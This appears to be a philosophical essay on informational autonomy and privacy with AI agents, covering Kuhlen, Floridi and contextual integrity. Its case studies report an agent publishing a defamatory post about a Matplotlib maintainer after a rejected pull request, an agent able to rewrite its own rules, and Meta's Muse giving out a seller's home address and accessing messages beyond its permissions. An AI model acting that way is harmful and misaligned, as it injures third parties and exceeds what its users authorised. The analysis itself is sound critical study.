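Kuhlen (1999) wrote about delegation well before today's agents existed. In the conference paper *Information Engineering - Trust Engineering*, he described information work as the work of intermediaries, who stand between people and the knowledge they need. Librarians used to do this work, and he saw technical assistants taking it over. He paid particular attention to communication assistants, and counted managing trust among the conditions for electronic information products to succeed. In the subtitle of a book published the same year, he asks what informational autonomy means and how people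 can secure trust in such assistants.

The essay on Google, which cites search counts from January 2005, explains why trust becomes so important. People have more questions than they used to and less patience for finding the answers, so they hand the job to programs. They cannot check the results, because the methods are so complex that even experts barely understand them. Kuhlen borrows the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people who face complex systems they cannot in principle understand have to trust them, to make up for the control they lack. Kuhlen finds this "almost perfidious", since it implies that a provider can win more blind trust by making its system harder to understand.

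He admits that the trust is not completely blind, because people usually base it on good experiences or on the word of someone they take for an expert. But both are substitutes for judging the result.

This alone is no objection to delegation, since patients trust surgeons in much the same way. Whether trust is reasonable depends on whether bad performance would come to light. A surgeon's failures tend to be noticeable, and other surgeons can examine them, but an agent's failures may leave no trace. The woman finds her hotel clean and quiet and concludes that her agent chooses well. She would notice a dirty room at once, but not that the agent had passed over a better hotel for less money. Ten pleasant trips would therefore be good evidence that the agent can book a decent room, but poor evidence that it searched on her behalf.

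Kuhlen described trust as a success factor in 1999, but trust benefits the seller whether or not the product is trustworthy. A friendly tone may produce trust as effectively as an accurate search, and more cheaply.

### Why Kuhlen calls it ambivalent

Kuhlen has no doubt that search engines increase people's ability to act on good information. He compares them with the *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert, which helped citizens become independent of the better-informed nobility and clergy. The *Encyclopédie* also included everyday knowledge, such as a recipe for drinking chocolate. Google offers everyday knowledge many millions of times a day to anyone with an internet connection.

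Kuhlen's doubts begin with a distinction between informational autonomy and knowledge autonomy. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant told people to use their own understanding, and mocked those who let a book think for them, a pastor supply their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. Kuhlen takes from this an ideal of knowledge autonomy, or at least of having enough judgement to assess whether information is true and relevant to one's aims. He concedes that nobody has ever known everything they needed to know. Informational autonomy is a less demanding ideal, the freedom and the right to access existing knowledge and to acquire the skill needed to do so.

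Kuhlen sees the lesser ideal replacing the greater one. People no longer look things up in order to learn them, because they can look them up again tomorrow. They then lack the prior knowledge they need to judge the next answer. They also stop exercising even informational autonomy, because assistants do the searching. According to Kuhlen, such machines take over targeted search, comparison, and the planning and execution of complex actions. Abilities that used to mark people as autonomous in handling information become, in his words, marks of "autonomous technology". He also warns that the machines begin to define the problem when people had asked only for an answer. This fairly describes an agent that widens the travel dates when asked for a cheap flight.

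The same service both extends what people can find out and weakens their ability to assess it. Kuhlen does not want to go back, which he thinks would be an illusion. He says search engines give a false impression of an autonomy that never existed in that form, and concludes that Google may be necessary for autonomy in an information society but is certainly not sufficient. People also have to judge what they find, compare it with what they know and use it for their own purposes.

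Parts of the argument are out of date. A search engine gave its users a list of sources they could open, whereas an agent may give them a finished booking. But an agent can also show the pages it visited and give a reason for each choice, which no search ranking did in 2005. The woman could check these, provided the stated reasons were the real ones. The essay also offers little evidence for so broad a claim about society. Kuhlen cites psychological work on how readily people credit software with intelligence, and a German study of students who were poor at finding specialist information, but no research that follows the same people's judgement over time.

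### Whether the two sides belong together

The court limited what others could know about people, while Kuhlen wanted people to have access to knowledge themselves. It is debatable whether one concept should cover both. Gartner (2023) offers a way to test this in *Influenceable Autonomy and Predictable Freedom in the IoE*, a doctoral thesis in law and technology. He divides autonomy into three dimensions and asks, for any decision, which of them somebody or something has constrained.

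Intrinsic autonomy concerns whether a person's wants agree with one another and with what she does. In one of Gartner's examples, someone who wants to live frugally watches videos about camping and now wants to buy a tent at once. This conflict makes whatever he does next less autonomous, unless he reflects and finds that closeness to nature matters more to him than the money. Relational autonomy concerns external constraints, which may be factual, normative or social. Informational autonomy, which Gartner also calls transparency-related, concerns constraints on what a person knows. A voter who receives false information about whether she may vote faces an informational constraint. Someone who is denied a loan because of a social credit score he has never heard of faces a relational one, according to Gartner.

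The credit score example is awkward for the two-sided definition. Gartner's informational dimension closely matches the definition's second side, access to information, but the example concerns data that others hold about a person and falls under a different heading. One reply is that Gartner himself says his dimensions overlap, and that the man's ignorance of his score is also an informational constraint, because he can't correct an error in a score he doesn't know about. The census judgment links the two sides, since the information a person needs includes what others know about her.

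That reply does not cover every case. An employer might openly require the woman to hand over her medical file. She knows exactly who will read it and why, so she lacks no information, but she has lost control over who learns of her operation. In Gartner's terms, this is a relational constraint. The first side, control over information, is therefore partly about power, and better transparency would not restore that control. It still makes sense to keep both sides under one name because the same delegation affects both. However, a gain on one side cannot simply cancel a loss on the other.

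Gartner's scheme also shows what informational autonomy leaves out. The woman who says yes to her sister out of guilt may know everything relevant and have kept private whatever she wanted to, but she is still under an intrinsic constraint. Gartner also holds that constraints can be strong or weak, so one misleading hotel review does not make a booking unfree. He applies the scheme mainly to single decisions and uses those to judge a person's autonomy overall. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) likewise focus on how AI affects autonomy within particular domains rather than in general.

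Lawyers might object to resting a philosophical concept on a court judgment, and Gartner agrees that courts usually balance the interests in a dispute rather than endorse a theory of autonomy. But he treats the German census case as an exception because the court expressly held that certain intrusions harm a person's capacity for self-determination.

### Heinrichs's argument for disclosure

Most writing on digital assistants treats their collection of information as harmful to autonomy. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* argues that dealing with AI agents may reduce people's control over their information, which reduces their control over important parts of their lives, and hence their autonomy. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues almost the reverse in *Why Digital Assistants Need Your Information to Support Your Autonomy* (2021), published in Schleidgen, Wolkenstein and Friedrich's collection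 *Information in Interactions between Humans and Machines*.

1. One way to govern one's own life is to set goals explicitly, pursue them and monitor one's progress.
2. This takes accurate information about one's own conduct, which people are bad at collecting by themselves.
3. Digital assistants treat a life as a set of tasks to optimise. That model suits this way of living, and it is also why they need so much data.
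4. An assistant that has a person's information can therefore support her autonomy, in a way that an assistant without it could not.

The first premise is modest because it describes only one of several modes of self-determination. Someone saving for a house or recovering from a knee operation is in this mode for part of the day. A wedding fits it badly. The woman may have goals for her journey, but being on good terms with her sister isn't really a task with a measurable optimum, so an agent that treated it as one would probably send too many emails.

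Research on care robots supports the second premise, since it calls for people to know their own patterns of behaviour. But there is a gap between the second premise and the third. The woman's agent may learn from ten years of messages that she agrees to everything her sister asks. If the agent tells her this, she can decide whether to go on like that, but if it only uses the pattern to draft her next reply, she learns nothing about herself. The argument works when the agent gives the information back to the person in a form she can use.

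It also assumes that the assistant works for her. *How your digital helper may undermine your welfare, and our democracy* warns that a digital assistant may ultimately serve the interests of others, and if it does, everything she tells it helps it serve them better. Heinrichs responds to worries about bad influence by arguing that autonomy requires the chance to engage with influences, whether they help or hinder a person, rather than surroundings that serve only her true preferences. That seems right for a pushy salesman but is less convincing for a hidden commission, because a person cannot engage with an influence she has no way of noticing.

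### The two sides in conflict

Even with a loyal agent, better service tends to require more disclosure. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* gives the example of a device that continuously monitors someone's health. The device may let a person receive care at home instead of moving into an institution, but they give up some privacy. Many people would accept that trade-off, and it would be odd to call them less autonomous overall for doing so.

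In the wedding trip the bargain comes in instalments.

| What the agent may use | What it can do better | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The town and the date | List hotels with free rooms | Almost nothing about her |
| Her calendar | Fit the journey between the Friday meeting and the family dinner | Her working hours and other appointments |
| Her family's messages | Find out where her relatives are staying, and whom she might prefer to avoid | The quarrel between her sister and their mother |
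| The clinic's letter | Ask for a ground-floor room | The operation |

Every row brings a real improvement. The third row also involves information that is not hers alone, since her sister and mother wrote about each other without expecting a booking program to read it.

The conflict is narrower than the table suggests, because an agent seldom needs the whole of a source. The words "ground floor, please" work as well as the clinic's letter. The woman could type them herself, but she used an agent largely so that she wouldn't have to think of such things. Designers also have a reason to ask for the whole source, since they cannot know beforehand which detail will be useful. In 2024 Microsoft developed Recall, a tool that took a screenshot every few seconds to help users find things they had looked at before. After the outcry over Recall, Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still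 needs to earn your trust* pointed out that such screenshots are only a small part of what an assistant would need to deliver on its promises.

An agent could improve the woman's access to information in some ways without reducing her control over information about herself. It could list the hotels it rejected, show the full price with fees and disclose who pays its maker, all without learning anything more about her. If a company offers better information only in return for more data, the reason may be commercial rather than technical.

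Agents might protect people's control over their information. Peschl et al. propose personal assistant software that would help people manage how websites process their data, which few have the time to do properly. But such an assistant has to learn what its user wants to keep private. A reliable list of what a user wants to hide from her mother, her employer and her insurer would be more sensitive than most of the items on it.

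Checking what the agent did raises a similar problem. To find out in September why the cousin is offended, the woman needs a record of what the agent read, what it wrote and when. A more complete record lets her check better, but it also reveals more to anyone else who gets hold of it. She could have the agent delete everything after each task, but then she would have to trust its account of the cousin's invitation.

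## Floridi's information ethics applied to AI agents

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi would describe the woman going to the wedding, the agent that books her hotel and the record it keeps of the booking as informational entities. Floridi (2013) sets out the theory in *The Ethics of Information*. He developed the parts most relevant to agents with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, some twenty years before ordinary users could give a program access to their inbox and payment card.

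### Persons, programs and records

Moral theories usually start by deciding who or what can be wronged. For Kant it was rational beings, for utilitarians it is anything that can suffer, and for many environmental philosophers it is every living thing. Floridi includes everything that exists. He reasons that we can describe any entity as a bundle of data with ways of interacting with other entities. A woman has a date of birth, a bad knee and a habit of saying yes to her sister. An AI agent has its code, settings and memory, and a record has its entries. Together, these entities make up the infosphere, a term modeled on "biosphere" that covers people and paper files as well as the internet.

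In Floridi's theory, an action is wrong if it damages informational entities or leaves the infosphere poorer. He calls such damage entropy, meaning destruction, corruption or loss, not disorder as physicists measure it. He draws four principles from this: do not cause entropy, prevent it, remove it, and help informational entities to flourish. Every entity has an equal but minimal claim to exist and develop, which stronger claims can override.

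Suppose an AI agent tidies a woman's inbox while looking for a hotel's reply, and permanently deletes messages in which her sister and mother quarrelled. A utilitarian would ask whether anyone is worse off. Floridi would add that deleting the messages needs a reason because it destroys something, even if nobody ever looks for them.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Floridi's book ends with replies to nineteen objections, among them that the theory is inapplicable and that its equal treatment of all entities is untenable. One complaint is that giving data moral worth explains very little. Spam, for example, is also an informational entity. If its moral claim is so weak that the slightest human convenience outweighs it, the claim never affects what people should do. If the claim is any stronger, people need a serious reason to delete spam. The philosopher Philip Brey has suggested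 that lifeless things deserve respect because of their value to people. That explains equally well why deleting the quarrel was wrong, since the sister might want to read it again.

A defender could treat the claim as a default, so that whoever destroys something has to justify it. This is a sensible rule for software that can delete an archive in a second, but it gives poor guidance when a person wants information deleted. The woman may want the agent's full record deleted because it mentions her operation. Under Floridi's theory, the deletion is one loss and her exposure is another, and it is hard to see how to compare them except by asking what she needs. His other tools are more useful, and people can use them without believing that all information has moral worth.

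### The agent at two levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of observable features that someone chooses when describing a system. A guest describes a hotel by its price, location and beds, while a fire inspector describes it by its exits and alarms. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither gives the other person the information they need. Floridi wants people to state which level they are using, because two people can argue about whether something is an agent only because they have chosen different features.

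In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give three criteria for being an agent at a given level. The table applies them to the wedding trip, once with the features the woman can see and once with those a developer can see.

| Criterion | What the woman sees | What a developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus | The hotel writes that it is full, and the agent looks for another | A new message enters the model's input, and the model produces different text |
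| Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus | At three in the morning it checks fares, though nobody has written to it | A timer in the program starts the check |
| Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state | She turns down two hotels without a lift, and it stops suggesting them | The program adds a line to a memory file, which it reads before every search |

At the developer's level, the software does not meet the third criterion. The change that looked to the woman like a new rule is only a new entry in a file, which the program uses in the same way as before. Whether the software meets the second criterion is less clear, since that depends on whether the timer counts as part of the system. The same software is therefore an agent at the woman's level and a program following fixed rules at the developer's.

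Autonomy in this list is close to machine autonomy, not personal autonomy.

One objection is that this makes agency too easy to give and take away. A vending machine with a few clever features might count as an agent if it is described coarsely enough, and the woman might not if she is described as a mass of neurons. Floridi answers that people choose a level for a purpose, and a level can suit its purpose well or badly. The woman's own level is better for predicting what the software will do on Friday, but she needs the developer's level to find out why it ignored her budget.

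### The Matplotlib case

The choice of level had practical consequences in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, had proposed a change to speed up Matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to the agent's log, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files, and the project's automated build failed almost immediately. It then narrowed the change to three places, where it claimed to have cut the running time by 36%.

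Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project accepts new code only if a human is involved and can show that they understand it. In a second post, he adds that he had found this improvement himself and written it up as a practice task for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who supplied it.

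According to its next log entry, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent responded by searching Shambaugh's record of contributions, where it found that the project had accepted a similar speed improvement from him. It then published a post accusing him of hypocrisy, ego and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed request. The entry gives the length of the affair as two hours, but the previous day's entry already mentions the proposal, so the figure may be wrong. Willison (2026), an outside observer writing on 12 February, also describes the agent replying to the rejection with a link to its post. By Shambaugh's account, the post mixed personal information from the wider internet with invented details. The agent later published an apology.

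It is less certain who decided on the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Taken literally, one line of the statement means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

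The operator also released the agent's "soul document", the text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and rules. It encouraged strong opinions, told the agent not to back down when it was right, and called it a "scientific programming God". It also told the agent not to be an asshole, so the attack arguably broke one of the few written limits on the agent's behavior.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. His best evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. His post on the forensics shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No human works on that schedule, but the operator could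 have messaged the agent at any point, and no independent person has seen their exchanges.

### Accountability and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility, though people who ask who did something usually want to know about both. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or harmful act. It is responsible if it is open to praise or blame, which requires mental states such as intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of a good act, and we can say this without assuming that the dog has moral principles.

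Floridi and Sanders judge whether an agent is good or evil using only what an observer can see. Someone sets a threshold on the chosen features, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if even one violates it. Suppose the threshold is that no account may publish invented claims about a named individual. If Shambaugh is right that the Matplotlib agent published such claims, it violated the threshold, and GitHub could have blocked the account for that reason without settling whether a language model has a mind. Floridi and Sanders propose sanctions such as modifying, disconnecting or deleting the software.

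The distinction also covers harms that fit older categories badly. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders start from the traditional division of evil into moral, such as war and torture, and natural, such as floods and disease. They argue that autonomous software has produced a hybrid class. If the operator is telling the truth, the attack on Shambaugh belongs in that class, because nobody intended it but it wasn't a natural event either.

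Other philosophers use "accountable" very differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Helen Nissenbaum and Arthur Kuflik focus on accountability as answerability, which concerns who has to explain what happened. An agent can generate an explanation, and this one generated an apology, but it loses nothing if the explanation is bad. In that sense, only the operator or another person could be accountable for the attack. To understand a claim that "the agent is accountable", a reader needs to know which meaning the writer intends.

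Kenneth Himma objects to calling such software a moral agent. He holds that moral agency requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and that both presuppose consciousness. Bernd Carsten Stahl argues that a moral agent has to understand what information means, and that a computer only processes data. Stahl's point is harder to check now than when he made it in 2004. A reader could easily take the Matplotlib agent's fluent writing about prejudice and discrimination for understanding, even though a model trained on a vast number of angry blog posts can produce another one without understanding any of them.

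Floridi and Sanders could concede nearly all of this. They never claimed that a moral agent in their sense has free will or a mind, so the dispute is partly about how the term should be used. The dispute still matters because most people who hear software called a moral agent will assume it can take some of the blame.

Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argue that computer systems are products of human design and use, and that choosing a level of abstraction that leaves out the designers and users is not neutral. This choice can let people avoid responsibility. Blaming a system for one's own choices is common and is known as agency laundering. The operator wrote that they did not know why the agent had "decided" to publish the attack. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduced, the agent disputed the operator's responsibility on the grounds that the operator had told it to avoid arguments only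 after the event. This is an odd defence, since people mainly blame the operator for not giving such guidance earlier.

The best reply is that calling the agent the source of the attack does not reduce the blame on the person who ran it, just as calling a dog the source of a bite does not excuse an owner who left the gate open. This seems right but incomplete. Finding the person to blame requires a description that includes people, and Johnson and Miller are right that the level of abstraction at which software looks most like an agent tends to leave people out.

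*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The question is practical for OpenClaw, whose standard soul document invites the agent to rewrite it. Shambaugh cannot tell whether the operator or the agent wrote the most combative lines, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not backing down appeared.

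If the operator wrote the lines, they are to blame for what they told the agent to be. If the agent added them, the operator is still to blame for leaving a program that could rewrite its own rules running with a public blog and hardly any supervision. Self-editing changes what the operator did wrong, and perhaps how serious it was, but the agent doesn't take the blame in their place. OpenClaw's developers also chose to ship a file that invites editing, though they knew much less than the operator about how this agent would be used.

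### Harms that nobody chose

Some harms have no single source at any level. They are cases of what Floridi calls distributed morality, in which many actions, each neutral or nearly so, combine to produce something good or bad that none of the people involved chose. Floridi's own examples are beneficial and include peer-to-peer lending and small donations through the website JustGiving.

The same mechanism can do harm. For example, forty wedding guests might each have an agent that reserves two refundable rooms to keep the guest's options open. Each reservation is harmless on its own and within what the guest authorized. Together, the reservations fill every hotel in town, prices rise, and an uncle who books by telephone cannot find a room. The agents cancel half the rooms a week before the wedding, which is too late for him. Nobody has behaved badly, and checking the agents one at a time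 would show nothing wrong.

In the Matplotlib case, distributed morality describes the background better than the attack, which was harmful by itself. Shambaugh reports a surge of low-quality contributions from people using coding agents, which strains the volunteers who review them. Reviewing one weak request takes a maintainer a few minutes, but hundreds of them can use up the time that would have gone to helping beginners.

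Still, several people had made the attack easier without intending it. OpenClaw's developers made agents simple to set up, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Other people then spread the post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post without the rest of the discussion.

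Critics might say that if nobody chose a harm, nobody has to answer for it, which would excuse the operator. Floridi's response is to look for what he calls infraethics, the shared arrangements that make good outcomes more likely and bad ones less likely. Matplotlib's rule that a human must be involved in every contribution is one example. Shambaugh asks for others, including a way to trace agents to the people who run them. These measures mostly help with future incidents and do not show how to divide the blame for the last one. It would be a mistake to divide it equally, because the operator could have stopped the agent at any time, while someone who shared the post could only have chosen not to share it.

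### Privacy as part of who a person is

Floridi's 2005 theory of privacy follows from his description of people as informational entities. If a person's information makes her who she is, then "my" in "my information" means what it does in "my body", not what it does in "my car". Someone who takes her medical history has taken hold of part of her, which is more than trespassing on her property. In the 2013 book, Floridi calls this a move "from intrusion to abduction". He understands the right to privacy as protection against unknown, undesired or unintended changes to one's identity.

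Suppose the agent tells the hotel about the woman's knee operation to get her a ground-floor room. On Floridi's account, the agent has changed who she is at the hotel, because information about her is part of her. The receptionist greets her as a patient, asks about her knee and offers her a chair, when she had hoped to arrive simply as the bride's cousin. If she merely owned the information, the agent would only have given the hotel a copy of her property.

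Informational friction, which Floridi's book calls ontological friction, affects how easily such things happen. It is everything that hinders the flow of information, such as a thick wall, a locked drawer or the tedium of reading ten years of email. Other things being equal, people can learn less about one another when there is more friction.

The clinic's letter and the emails about the family quarrel had been in the same inbox for months. They were fairly safe there, mainly because nobody had the time or inclination to read everything. An agent with access to the whole inbox removes most of that friction, because it can find both in seconds, connect them and put the result in an email. The friction falls as soon as the woman connects her accounts, even if the agent never sends anything it shouldn't.

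Shambaugh lost this kind of friction without delegating anything to anyone. His contributions to Matplotlib were already public, so the agent revealed no secret by citing them. But the agent needed only a few commands to find them. A human critic would probably have had to spend an evening on the research, and few people care enough about a rejected change to a charting library to do that.

Floridi also recognises that digital technology can add friction, as passwords and encryption do. A personal agent could do the same by answering a website's questions with as little information as possible. But more friction is not always better for the person. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs that collect text. An article about the incident on the news site Ars Technica included quotations he had never written, which the site later admitted were produced by AI. He guesses that an AI tool failed to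 open his page and made up plausible quotations instead. If so, blocking AI programs contributed to his being misquoted.

Floridi treats privacy as a matter of identity, which lets him explain why the post did more than reveal facts. It changed how Shambaugh would appear to strangers and, he fears, to an employer's AI system checking his job application. But the claim that people consist of their information is hard to take literally. The statement that Shambaugh is insecure is not part of him merely because it is about him. If it were, a truthful critic would injure him just as a dishonest one would, and his own posts would injure the operator. Floridi needs a way to distinguish the information that makes a person who she is from other information about her. The objections he answers include the charge that he has not supplied one.

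### The missing account of self-government

Floridi's theory offers little help in judging whether a person still governs her own life. In the earlier example, two women's agents ran for the same half hour, one with limits the woman had set herself and the other with settings her husband had locked. The agents could make the same bookings, send the same messages and leave every record intact. An observer who counted only damage to informational entities would find no difference between the two cases. One could describe the second woman's lack of authority as damage to her, but only after deciding that a person ought to have such authority. Oshana's theory of autonomy gives a reason to think so, and once someone has noticed the loss, Floridi's theory provides a way to describe it.

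Floridi could reply that his fourth principle asks people to help informational entities flourish, and that a human being presumably flourishes partly by running her own life. His theory of privacy comes closer to defending autonomy, because it protects people against changes to their identity that they do not want. But neither the principle nor the theory explains what makes a want someone's own, the question that divided Frankfurt from his critics. Kuhlen's informational autonomy does not answer that question either, though it at least starts from what a person needs to know to act.

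In the example of the email to the sister, a reply that repeats the woman's habit of saying yes contains no errors, reveals nothing private and matches everything in her record. She would not endorse that answer, even though it accurately reflects who she has been.

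## What happens to personal information when an agent acts

Informational friction helps explain why personal information moves so easily once an agent has access to an inbox. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses which of those movements are acceptable. On her view, people respect privacy when they share information according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient tells her doctor things she would never tell her employer. The doctor does not invade her privacy by listening, but he would by repeating those things to her employer, even if the employer had no interest in them.

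### The five parameters of a flow

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* describes these norms using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which people in that setting pass it on. In the wedding trip, one flow of information fits the norms and another does not.

| Parameter | Travel dates to the hotel | Medical note to the hotel |
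|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman, through her agent | The woman, through her agent |
| Recipient | The hotel | The hotel |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Arrival and departure dates | A knee operation, from the clinic's letter |
| Terms of transmission | A guest tells a hotel what it needs to hold a room | A clinic writes to a patient in confidence, and she decides who else may know |

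Sender, recipient and subject are the same in both columns, so asking who is telling whom is not enough. A list of secrets would not help much either, because it is appropriate to tell a physiotherapist about the operation, and also the hotel if the woman would like the staff to know. *Say Something Else* (2026), a paper on contextual privacy in language-model agents, notes that people often disagree about what counts as a violation, depending on their experiences and preferences. The woman's sister, for example, might be happy to tell any receptionist about a knee operation.

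Norms can also be mistaken or out of date. Nissenbaum's method for such cases is to find where a new practice departs from existing norms, then weigh whether the departure serves the purposes of the setting, the people involved and society. Telling the hotel about the woman's operation departs from the clinic's norm of confidentiality. It gets her a ground-floor room, but the agent could have got the room by just asking for one. The disclosure would be easier to defend if the hotel needed to know which guests could not manage the stairs in a fire.

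The theory works best where customs are settled, and those for AI agents are not. Most people could say what a hotel may know about a guest, but few could say whether the software booking the hotel may read the clinic's letter to determine that it is irrelevant.

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* distinguishes weak access, in which a person or system acquires someone's information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. If an agent is only capable of weak access, it embarrasses nobody just by reading someone's letter. The risk comes later, when a company employee reads the agent's records or another program uses them to refuse a mortgage without human review. According to the paper, agents will probably also learn more than other software does, because people readily confide in something that converses with them. Some early studies suggest that people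 disclose more to such systems than to other people.

### A home address on Facebook Marketplace

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's address, according to *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. When the buyer arrived at Robb's home late at night, within a day of Robb handing over the sale, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about any of this. The buyer had driven for half an hour, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, and left angry.

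Muse technically had permission to give out the address, contrary to TechRadar's headline. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered a pickup address. But he assumed that the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived, so the disclosure went beyond the mandate he thought he had given it.

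Sellers on Marketplace give buyers their addresses all the time, so the type of information and the recipient were both normal. The problem was the terms, because a seller ordinarily gives out an address after deciding to sell to that buyer, and for a time when he expects to be at home. Filtering out home addresses would have prevented every collection in person, but a filter that let buyers have them would have let this message through.

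Robb is the main source for the story, and he makes his living from posts about gadgets. But Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. It also acknowledged to the Associated Press that Muse had made a separate error when it suggested to another buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set.

### Where users lose control

Robb lost control of his information when he granted access, before Muse disclosed anything. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card also gets the card's entire transaction history and can read it within seconds. The user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

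The German court's warning about combining harmless data also applies when a user approves each source separately. The woman may be comfortable letting her agent read her calendar, which lists a weekly appointment at 9.15 with no description, and her bank statements, which show weekly payments to a physiotherapist. She agreed to each, but probably never thought about the two together. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes connecting information across apps as the main strength of a personal agent, so a company could not remove this risk without removing much of what it sells.

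An agent can also infer things that nobody has written down. It could conclude from the appointments, the request for a ground-floor room and a cancelled dance class that the woman has trouble walking. Contextual integrity is hard to apply to an inferred fact because the fact did not come from any one setting, so it is unclear whose norms should govern it.

Stored memory carries information from one task into the next. A personal agent builds up a long-running profile of its user, and one called Instinct keeps notes on its conversations so that the user need not repeat her preferences. This is convenient when she books another hotel, but she may not want the agent to use stored details about her knee when it later fills in a job application. Meta lets users delete Muse's message history and other information, and OpenAI lets them switch off memory sharing between ChatGPT and its new agents,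 called dots, though this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

Agents often use add-ons made by other companies, and the model writes the request that each add-on receives. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that letting an agent read something does not give it permission to share it with a third party. A postal address belongs in a delivery order, for example, but not in a question to product support. The woman's agent might use an add-on to convert the hotel's price into her currency, and send it the full booking when it needed only the price. She would see the converted price and have no reason to suspect that the agent had shared the rest of her booking.

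The last loss affects people who never used the agent. As Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press, an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., says that Muse suggested an article to him based on a text conversation with his podcast co-host, although Aten had never let it read his messages. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he then found the agent copying his message database and that it had reached row 187,462.

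Meta denies that this can happen without the user's consent. A spokesman said that users must turn on both Apple's Full Disk Access setting and a connector for Messages. Aten says he did not grant those permissions. In either version, the co-host had no say. In early October Apple announced new controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history on its computers, but did not name any agent.

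### Tests of what agents disclose

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents disclose more information than a task needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), an early test, gave web agents realistic tasks and checked whether they used sensitive information only where necessary. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all tended to use information they did not need. Two larger tests from 2026 cover newer models and follow information from one application to another.

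For *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) built a simulated workspace of six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of their 117 scenarios contains an ordinary request, a recipient, items the agent must include and items it must leave out. In one, a user who is going out asks the agent to check the to-do list and send Nora a status update with whatever remains. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all twelve items, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

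Across fifteen agents, the average leakage rate was 67.9%, and twelve of the fifteen leaked in more than half of the scenarios. More capable agents did not necessarily leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Opus 4.7 included everything it should in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

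The agents in these tests received the contents of the applications as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two of them operate the applications on screen. In that setting, Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 8 of 10. There were few runs, but there is no sign in them that a realistic interface makes agents more careful.

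*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, ran twelve agents five times each on 936 tasks across eleven applications, such as Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected item reaches someone who should not have it. The table shows six of the agents, each named by its model and harness.

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Leaked on first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
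|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model leaks more in one harness than in another, so a user cannot tell from the model's name how well an agent protects personal information. The last column matters to regular users because an agent that handles a request properly today may leak when it gets the same request next week.

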